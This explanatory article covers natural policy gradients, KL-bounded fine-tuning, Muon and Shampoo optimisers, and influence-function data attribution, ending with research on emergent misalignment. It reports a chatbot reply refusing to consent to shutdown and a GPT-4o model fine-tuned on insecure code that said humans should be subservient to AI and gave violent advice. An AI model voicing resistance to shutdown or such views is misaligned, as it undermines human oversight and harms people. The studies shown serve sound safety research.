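In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Steps that are too large do more harm here than in ordinary training, because the policy also generates the data for the next step. Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* that an unstable policy collects poor data, which makes recovery hard.

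Sham Kakade applied the natural gradient to reinforcement learning in 2001. His natural policy gradient averages the Fisher matrix over the states that the current policy visits, then multiplies the gradient of the expected reward by the inverse of that average. Huo and colleagues use a toy problem with two states in which one logit is a fixed multiple of its parameter. If the multiple is 10 instead of 1, the gradient is 10 times as large and each unit of the parameter moves the logit 10 times as far, so plain gradient steps change the logit 100 times as fast. The Fisher matrix entry for that parameter also grows by a factor of 100, so multiplying by the inverse matrix removes the effect.

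Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, explicitly limits the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. It finds the natural gradient direction with the conjugate gradient method, then measures the actual KL divergence and shortens the step if necessary. This check addresses the finite-step errors in the table above. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and does so without computing the Fisher matrix.

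Approximating the Fisher matrix to save memory can discard the geometry it encodes. Huo and colleagues replace the matrix with λI + ssᵀ, where s is the score of a single sampled action. The gradient from that sample is As, where A measures how much better the action was than average. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse of the replacement matrix gives As/(λ + ‖s‖²), so for a single sample the method only rescales the plain gradient without changing its direction. The method was still faster than Adam and a trust-region baseline on standard control tasks.

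Developers who train chatbots on human preferences often use a KL penalty. They maximise the reward minus β times KL(π‖π₀), where π is the policy and π₀ is a fixed reference, usually the model before this stage of training. For a small first step away from π₀, the best change is F⁻¹g/β, with g now the gradient of the reward, so the penalty leads back to the natural gradient. If training continues to the optimum and the model can represent any distribution, the probability of each reply y to a prompt x becomes proportional to

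π₀(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/β]

where r is the reward. The exponential can overwhelm the reference. Suppose β is 0.1, and a faulty reward gives one bad reply 2 points more than every alternative. If the reference model produced that reply one time in a million, the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time.

### What a bound on average KL guarantees

A small KL divergence of a trained model from its reference limits how much any behaviour can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of replies to a single prompt differs between the two models by at most √(KL/2). The same bound holds when the probabilities and the KL divergence are both averaged over prompts. If the KL divergence for whole replies averages 0.02 nats, the two models' overall rates of harmful replies on those prompts can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

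For rare behaviour, we can get a tighter bound by sorting replies into harmful and harmless, because merging outcomes never increases the KL divergence. If the reference model gave harmful replies 0.1% of the time and KL(π‖π₀) is at most 0.02 nats, the new rate is at most about 1.2%, which still allows a twelvefold increase.

The guarantee is weak for individual prompts. An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model allows a divergence of 20 nats on one prompt in 1,000 if nothing changes on the others. Making a reply certain when its probability under the reference was q requires −log q nats, so 20 nats is enough to make the model always give a reply that previously had a probability of two in a billion. The bound also does not cover prompts left out of the average, and a model that stays close to a harmful reference keeps much of the harm.

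It also matters whether the divergence is measured per token or per reply. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an outcome to change by up to 50 percentage points.

Trust regions limit the size of each step but not the total change. A step of 0.01 nats has a Fisher length of √0.02, about 0.14, and the largest possible Fisher–Rao distance is π. About 22 such steps in a consistent direction could therefore take a model from one answer to an almost entirely different one. A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference applies to the total change, but it discourages divergence without setting a limit on it.

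### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Full natural gradient steps require far too much computation for large models, so methods such as K-FAC approximate them. Most developers have instead used Adam, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the square root of its averaged squared gradient. Newer optimisers use the fact that most parameters belong to matrices.

For a weight matrix W with gradient G, Shampoo accumulates L, the sum of GGᵀ over training steps, and R, the sum of GᵀG. Its original update is

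W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, M, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are pairs of output and input directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the gradient's strengths in each pair. Muon replaces every positive strength with 1 and steps along −UVᵀ. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times further in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both.

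Artemev and colleagues explain that Shampoo without accumulation is the same as Muon without momentum. In this case, Shampoo multiplies each strength σ by σ^(−1/2) on the left and again on the right, which leaves 1. Muon is now used at the largest scales. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) lists Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with it.

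One explanation of these methods is that they approximate curvature. *How Bregman Divergences Shape Shampoo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Shampoo as fitting a Kronecker product to the average of ggᵀ, where g lists the entries of G. This average resembles the empirical Fisher, since the gradients use labels from the data. But Shampoo divides by the square root of the fitted matrix, whereas the natural gradient divides by the Fisher matrix itself. If the mean squared gradient is 100 times larger in one direction, Shampoo shrinks the step there by a factor of 10, while a natural gradient based on the same matrix would shrink it by a factor of 100.

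The rival explanation is that Muon controls the spectral norm of the update, which is the largest factor by which the update can stretch a vector of activations. Among all updates with spectral norm at most 1, −UVᵀ gives the greatest first-order decrease in the loss. This derivation has the same form as the natural gradient's but uses a different measure of size. The spectral norm does not depend on which activations occur in practice or on what the later layers do with them.

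The two measures lead to different invariances. In the earlier example, doubling the activations and halving the weights doubles the gradient for those weights. Muon discards the gradient's size, so it takes the same step as before, which now changes the outputs twice as much. The natural gradient halves its step, so the outputs change by the same amount as before. Che notes that K-FAC is invariant to affine changes to the activations' coordinates, while spectral steps like Muon's generally are not.

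He also tested a hybrid that measures the size of an update with K-FAC-style matrices before applying Muon's rule. Over three runs each, its training loss was 0.38% lower than Muon's on the Penn Treebank text collection and 3.71% lower on a small Shakespeare dataset. On addition modulo 103, the hybrid reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums after 290 updates, compared with 2,320 for Muon, but this was a single run.

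### Does curvature account for their speed?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured curvature while training a language model with 124 million parameters. They split the fall in loss from each step into a first-order gain, −gᵀd, and a curvature penalty, ½dᵀHd, where H is now the Hessian of the loss. At equal validation loss, Muon and Adam had similar gains and step lengths, but Adam's penalty was larger. Per unit of squared step length, it averaged 1.76 times Muon's. On synthetic text, the gap grew with the imbalance between common and rare items.

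Moving equally far in each direction can lower the loss more than a plain gradient step. Suppose a loss has two independent directions, with curvatures 100 and 1 and slopes 10 and 1. A plain gradient step moves almost entirely in the steep direction, so the average curvature along it is 99, compared with 50.5 for an equal step. If each step has its best length, the plain step lowers the loss by 0.51 and the equal step by 0.60. A step that divides each slope by its curvature lowers the loss by 1. The equal step therefore reduces the effect of high curvature without measuring it, but lowers the loss less than a method that does measure it.

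The measurements show where Muon's advantage lies, but not that Muon works by estimating the Fisher matrix. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built Kaon, an optimiser that replaces the gradient's singular values with random numbers, and it closely matched Muon on GPT-2-scale models. They also tested a family of updates, (GGᵀ)^(−c)G, in which c = 0 is gradient descent and c = ½ is Muon. The best results came with c between ½ and 1, where weak directions get larger steps than strong ones. No norm of the kind used in the spectral explanation can produce such an update. Deleting the largest singular values improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon.

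These results count against the exact form of both explanations. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) likewise concludes from several other variants that equalising the singular values is effective but not necessary. But details of the curvature estimate can still matter for Shampoo. When Liu and colleagues changed only the criterion for fitting its Kronecker product, the validation loss of GPT-2 models changed. Underestimating small eigenvalues makes steps in the corresponding directions too large, and the better criteria avoided this.

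In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much an accurate curvature matrix could improve training. They used the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for softmax outputs, to train language models with 45 and 150 million parameters. Every run started after a short warm-up with AdamW, a version of Adam. To avoid storing the matrix, they replaced the model with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, then minimised the result with Muon.

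| Method | Steps to reach a validation loss of 3.25 |
|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | 54 |
| Gauss–Newton, one layer at a time | 78 |
| SOAP | 292 |
| Muon | about 16 times as many as full Gauss–Newton |

The result for separate layers suggests that most of the benefit remains without the interactions between layers. Using the exact loss on the linearised model instead of its quadratic approximation made little difference.

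These figures are step counts and don't measure computation. Each full Gauss–Newton step involved roughly 1,800 steps of Muon on the simplified problem, using about 240 million tokens in batches of about 131,000. The implementation was about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training. The advantage also depended on large batches. With a fixed total of 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly up to batches of 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, which allows only about 20 steps, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW stayed above 4.4. Abreu and colleagues also found a line search essential for stable training, which is consistent with the metric being accurate only for small steps.

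### Does the optimiser change what a model learns?

Explaining how fast a model trains does not necessarily explain which behaviour it learns. Large networks can fit their training data in many ways that differ on other inputs, and the optimiser can influence which of these a network learns. *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces* (2016) reported that different optimisers found different solutions with similar training and test error.

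Two theorems by Qu and colleagues give a small example. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, the input (2, 1) with target 1. Starting from zero with suitably shrinking steps, sign descent (a simplified form of Adam) reaches the weights (⅓, ⅓), while Muon without momentum reaches (0.4, 0.2). Both pairs of weights fit the training example exactly, but for the new input (0, 1) the first pair predicts 0.33 and the second predicts 0.2.

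Similar differences appear in trained networks. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) marked images of handwritten digits with a pixel whose position revealed the correct label. When the pixel later indicated a different label from the digit, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied more on the digit, while one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, however, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

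They also trained a two-layer transformer to continue cycles of the numbers 1 to 8. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3 or backward by 1 or 3. The model trained with SGD could also continue sequences that moved backward by 2, but the one trained with Muon did so poorly. They explain that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and can find a shared rule, while Muon learns many patterns at once and may store them separately. They base this explanation on simplified linear models and acknowledge that they did not study larger models.

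Batch size can alter this effect. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches partly restores the gradient sizes that Muon discards. When Muon updates a single number, it keeps only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 produce equal steps. If each gradient has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is sometimes wrong, and the average steps are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the model learns the stronger pattern faster. In vision and language models trained with Muon, smaller batches also led to representations with fewer dimensions. But noise is not always enough. In another test by Dragutinović and colleagues, a simplified Muon trained on batches still memorised the training combinations, while SGD found a rule that worked for new ones.

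The optimiser used to train a model can also affect which optimiser works better for fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lower when the optimiser stayed the same. The Muon-trained model's perplexity fell to 0.716 of its starting value with Muon and 0.739 with Adam, while the Adam-trained model's fell to 0.710 with Adam and 0.719 with Muon. Llama 2-7B, which was also trained with Adam, scored 61.7% on a school mathematics test after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. None of the experiments measured refusals, honesty or other behaviour central to safety.

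Using curvature-like information also doesn't push models in one consistent direction. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test in which networks learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their representations used fewer dimensions. By contrast, Dragutinović and colleagues found that training with simplified Muon, a closely related optimizer, produced a hidden layer that used more dimensions than one trained with SGD.

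## Do influence functions find the training data that caused an output?

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Frank Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. If the estimates are accurate, developers can trace a harmful output to particular documents without retraining the model for each one.

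### Deriving the estimate

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Training finds the parameters that minimise J. Now give example k an extra weight ε, so that the loss becomes

J(θ) + ε ℓₖ(θ)

Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/N. Call the new minimum θ(ε). The gradient of the reweighted loss is zero there:

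∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H dθ/dε + ∇ℓₖ = 0, where H is the Hessian of J at the original minimum. The parameters therefore shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ

By the chain rule, any smooth quantity f computed from the model, such as the log-probability of a reply, changes at the rate

−∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓₖ

This is the influence of example k on f. Multiplying it by −1/N gives the predicted change in f from removing the example. Researchers compute H⁻¹∇f once for each output they want to explain and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

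The simplest case is a model with one parameter θ, the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)² and the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence of that example on θ is 6. Removing it corresponds to ε = −1/5, so the predicted change in θ is −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

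The minimum of the reweighted loss moves by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), which the influence function approximates as 6ε. This omits the division by 1 + ε, which accounts for the curvature lost when an example is removed, here a fifth of the total. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. The estimate is too small by the same factor for all five numbers, so it ranks them correctly even in this small dataset.

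### Where the Fisher matrix replaces the Hessian

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, that the minimum is unique, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that the Hessian H has an inverse. Logistic regression with weight decay meets all three conditions if trained for long enough. Neural networks usually meet none of them, because developers stop training before the gradient reaches zero, many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and H can have zero or negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with negative curvature, the formula predicts that giving an example more weight will raise the loss on that example.

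Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding damping. Later researchers also replaced the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the influence becomes

−∇fᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ

Without damping, −F⁻¹∇ℓₖ is the natural gradient step for example k, so the influence is the first-order effect on f of taking that step. Replacing F + λI with the identity matrix gives gradient similarity, which measures the same effect for a plain gradient step.

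### What the damped estimate approximates

These repairs make the formula computable but also change its meaning. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. The first is that retraining starts from scratch, whereas the estimate describes a change to an existing model. The second is damping, which holds the parameters near their old values. The third is that a model that had not converged keeps improving on the rest of the data when training resumes, regardless of the removed example. The last two are the error of the linear approximation and the error in inverting the matrix. In networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer transformer, these two errors were small, and most of the difference came from the first three parts.

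They also identified what the damped estimate does approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function. For a model with softmax outputs, it is the setting of the parameters that minimises

average KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_old‖² + ε ℓₖ(θ)

where the average runs over the training inputs. For a small change d, the KL term is about ½dᵀFd and the last term changes by ε∇ℓₖᵀd. The minimum is then at d = −ε(F + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ, which is the damped formula. It describes a model that someone has nudged to do worse (or better) on one example while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they were.

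To test this, they trained networks on a tenth of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and removed 20 random examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the predicted changes in test loss and three versions of the actual changes.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the old parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
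| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rank correlations with the proximal response were lower in some networks, falling to 0.52 for LeNet. Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently if it had never seen a particular document, because that depends on the result of retraining without it.

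### Why retraining gives a blurred answer

Part of the mismatch may come from retraining. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the initial parameters or the order of the examples differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving out one example has a real effect, but that the effect is very small compared with this variation.

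Suppose removing one example raises the average test loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. To measure the effect with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing 100 such examples together raises the loss by 0.1, eight runs with them and eight without are enough. This is why most retraining tests remove large groups of examples. But a group test can't show that the score of any single example is accurate.

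Averaging over training runs can also hide a training point's effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

They also prove that influence functions can be valid even when the loss has no unique minimum. If stochastic gradient descent settles into a local minimum quickly enough, with suitably shrinking steps and some regularity conditions, the sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight converges to the influence formula at that minimum, except for a possible extra component along flat directions, where the Hessian is zero. On a small regression dataset, the correlation between the sensitivity and the formula reached about 0.9 late in training, and the extra component had little effect on the predictions. The theorem does not cover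 large models that developers stop training well before convergence.

### Influence functions for language models

Before 2023, the largest networks studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to a language model with 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, which was about as accurate as the usual iterative solver and far faster.

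One query was a reply in which a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. In general, influential passages were related to the queries more abstractly in larger models. However, a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

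Grosse and colleagues concluded that this sort of role-playing comes from imitating similar text rather than from sophisticated planning. That would be important for safety, but the evidence is indirect. The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the calculations used a pretrained model and covered only some of the layers and a fraction of the training text. The team checked the estimates against the proximal response, not against retraining, and they expected the method to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training.

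### Tests by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether highly ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained two GPT-2-type models, one on the full training data and one on the same data without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these questions, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

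The models' training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The three methods were gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which uses an empirical Fisher matrix of compressed gradients. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and training examples were ranked by the difference in their influence on the two.

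| Pattern or fact | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Relevant sentences in the top 10, best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% | worse |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | up to 51% | worse |
| "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | up to 51% | about equal |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
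| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 19% | 15% | 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% | worse |

The figures are for the models trained on the most text. BM25's perfect score on "The boy hurt himself" is unsurprising, because the incorrect sentence differs only in having "herself", and a search for one word finds plenty of sentences with reflexive pronouns. For this pattern and for "anymore", the influence methods also needed the incorrect sentence for comparison, which an investigator tracing a real output would seldom have.

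Facts were harder to trace. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top 10 mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a rescaling of the gradients that favours very short texts. But not every sentence without the fact is a mistake. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' scores by only three or four percentage points, so the models probably answered many of the questions with the help of other text. A sentence about Paris alone may have contributed to the answer, and labelling sentences as relevant or irrelevant doesn't show whether it did.

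Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence for each of 15 grammatical patterns. They then set aside every sentence that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from the same initial parameters with the same data order. Keeping both fixed removes much of the randomness that obscures the results of other retraining tests.

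Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on unseen test pairs more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, in the five cases where there were enough of them. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

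Many of the removed sentences had part of the relevant structure. One sentence removed for a pattern involving reflexive pronouns after a relative clause was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many sentences with the full pattern their filters missed. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned, where accuracy may be easy to disrupt.

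This is the best evidence here that influence scores pick out data with a causal effect on what a model does. It supports using the scores to choose a few per cent of a dataset, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked sentence caused an output or that a score predicts how much accuracy will change.

### Does a better curvature estimate give better attribution?

In small digit classifiers, influence scores are usually more accurate when they use a closer approximation to the Hessian. Hong and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 random seeds for each, and measured how well influence scores ranked the halves by their average effect on the outputs. Scores based on the exact Hessian did about as well as those based on the Fisher matrix, or slightly better. Accuracy fell with each further simplification, down to K-FAC. The differences between methods narrowed as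 training approached convergence.

The simplifications that distort the curvature matrix the most do not always reduce attribution quality the most. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix added very little error to the curvature matrix in the eight-layer network, but after only 10 epochs of training it accounted for most of the lost attribution quality.

| Simplification | Share of lost quality, 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
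|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix instead of Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The negative figure means attribution improved slightly at that step. Hong and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is large early in training and in deep networks.

For language models, the gains are less consistent. Sindlinger and colleagues found that gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest of their three methods. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, but TrackStar was slightly better on facts, even though it uses the empirical Fisher matrix, which is in theory a poorer estimate of curvature. Adding the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC, which gives EK-FAC, raised the average share of relevant sentences in the top 10 only from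 55.9% to 56.1%. They also note that gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC in earlier fine-tuning experiments. Some correction for curvature therefore seems worthwhile when tracing pretraining data, but there is little evidence yet that refining the correction further would change the results.

The choice between families of methods matters more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, a separate embedding model or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family, but agreement between families was low and depended on the task. Two investigators using methods from different families could therefore be led to quite different documents for the same output.

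### Following the training trajectory

Influence functions use only the finished model, while trajectory methods follow the effect of an example through the steps of training. If example k is left out of one step of gradient descent, the parameters move by η∇ℓₖ relative to the original run, where η is the learning rate divided by the batch size. Each later step t multiplies this difference by I − ηₜHₜ, where ηₜ is that step's learning rate and Hₜ is the Hessian for its batch. The dot product of the final difference with ∇f predicts the change in the output.

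The two approaches agree if the curvature stays constant and training continues for long enough. When an example has less weight at every step, the effects form a geometric series whose sum is H⁻¹∇ℓₖ/N, the influence estimate for removal. In the example with the mean, starting from 4 with a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted shift is −0.78 after 10 steps and −1.19 after 50, approaching −1.2. Along a flat direction, the series grows only in proportion to the number of steps, whereas H⁻¹ would be infinite, so stopping early has an effect similar to damping.

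According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, differentiating through all of training tends to work better than influence functions but requires more computation. TracIn, a simpler method, omits the curvature terms and adds up gradient similarities at several checkpoints. Sindlinger and colleagues left out MAGIC and SOURCE, two trajectory methods that are more accurate, because these methods don't scale well to many queries.

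Most trajectory methods also assume that the model was trained with plain SGD, but most developers use AdamW. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that follows AdamW's updates. It compares both versions' predictions with real training runs that skipped one example at one step and were otherwise identical. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

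| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, and for GPT-2 and Llama it raised the correlation by at least 74%. The remaining error came mainly from the linear approximation. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the missing example, because each step adds error. The method is therefore most reliable for examples that the model saw near the end of a fine-tuning run with a low learning rate.

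These tests also have a narrower target than leave-one-out retraining. Deng and colleagues asked what would have happened in one particular run if the model had missed an example once. This is useful for investigating why a specific model behaves as it does, but a developer who removes the example and retrains with a new random seed may see a different result.

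## Can influence functions find the data that makes a model misaligned?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it said humans should be subservient to AI, and in others it gave violent advice. The team's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported that the effect disappeared when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson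 on security.

Since the surrounding text can matter this much, reading a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it, but influence functions might. Researchers have tested whether their rankings of training examples predict the effect of filtering the data, whether correcting for curvature improves the rankings, and whether the top-ranked examples explain the misalignment.

### From a harmful tendency to a gradient

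An influence function requires a quantity that is differentiable with respect to the model's weights. A misalignment rate is measured by sampling replies and having another language model judge them, and automatic differentiation can't pass through either step.

The simplest substitute is the log-probability of some known harmful replies. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that this works poorly for long replies, because most of the tokens are harmless and dilute the signal from the harmful ones. They instead used a small set of human-checked unsafe training examples as the target. Gradient similarity to this set helped them find 97 unsafe conversations among more than 41,000 others, and retraining without the top-ranked examples made the model safer.

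Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used the judge's scores directly. If s(y) is the score of reply y to question x, the gradient of the expected score is

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

The right-hand side can be computed from just sampled replies, their scores and the gradients of their log-probabilities. Paulo and colleagues sampled 10 replies to each question from the misaligned model and subtracted the question's average score from each reply's score. If a question had only two replies, with scores of 9 (fully aligned) and 1, their weights would be +4 and −4. Anything their gradients have in common, such as the tendency to write in English or to give advice, would then cancel. The subtraction doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero.

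A third option is to attribute an activation instead of an output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction v in one layer's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". It attributes v·a, where a is that layer's activation when the model processes a test reply.

### Does the ranking predict the effect of filtering?

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. Replies that scored below 3 out of 9 counted as misaligned. After ranking the examples by influence, they removed a fifth of them and retrained 12 times per condition, with four sets of initial parameters and three data orders.

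| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies, correctly labelled all the advice as unsafe, but its confidence was a weaker guide than the influence scores to which examples mattered. Paulo and colleagues also trained on one tenth of the data at a time, ranked by influence. The top tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, the bottom tenth produced about 20 points less, and misalignment mostly rose with influence in between. Computing the scores from only half the questions gave similar results on the full set, so the ranking was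 not just fitted to particular questions.

The scores predict the order of the effects much better than their size. Training on a random 5% of the data caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, which could not happen if each example just added its own contribution. Filtering did not make the model safe, because the remaining examples were also bad advice. Part of the effect came from how well the model learned the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad advice within the training domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

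The rankings transferred only partly to other models, although all the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models tested became misaligned when trained on the same data. Scores from different training runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. They were not consistently higher between models from the same family. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually changed misalignment less than filtering with OLMo's own scores.

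Developers often face an easier problem, when harmful examples are mixed with harmless ones. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, used several methods to remove half the data, and retrained.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
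|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

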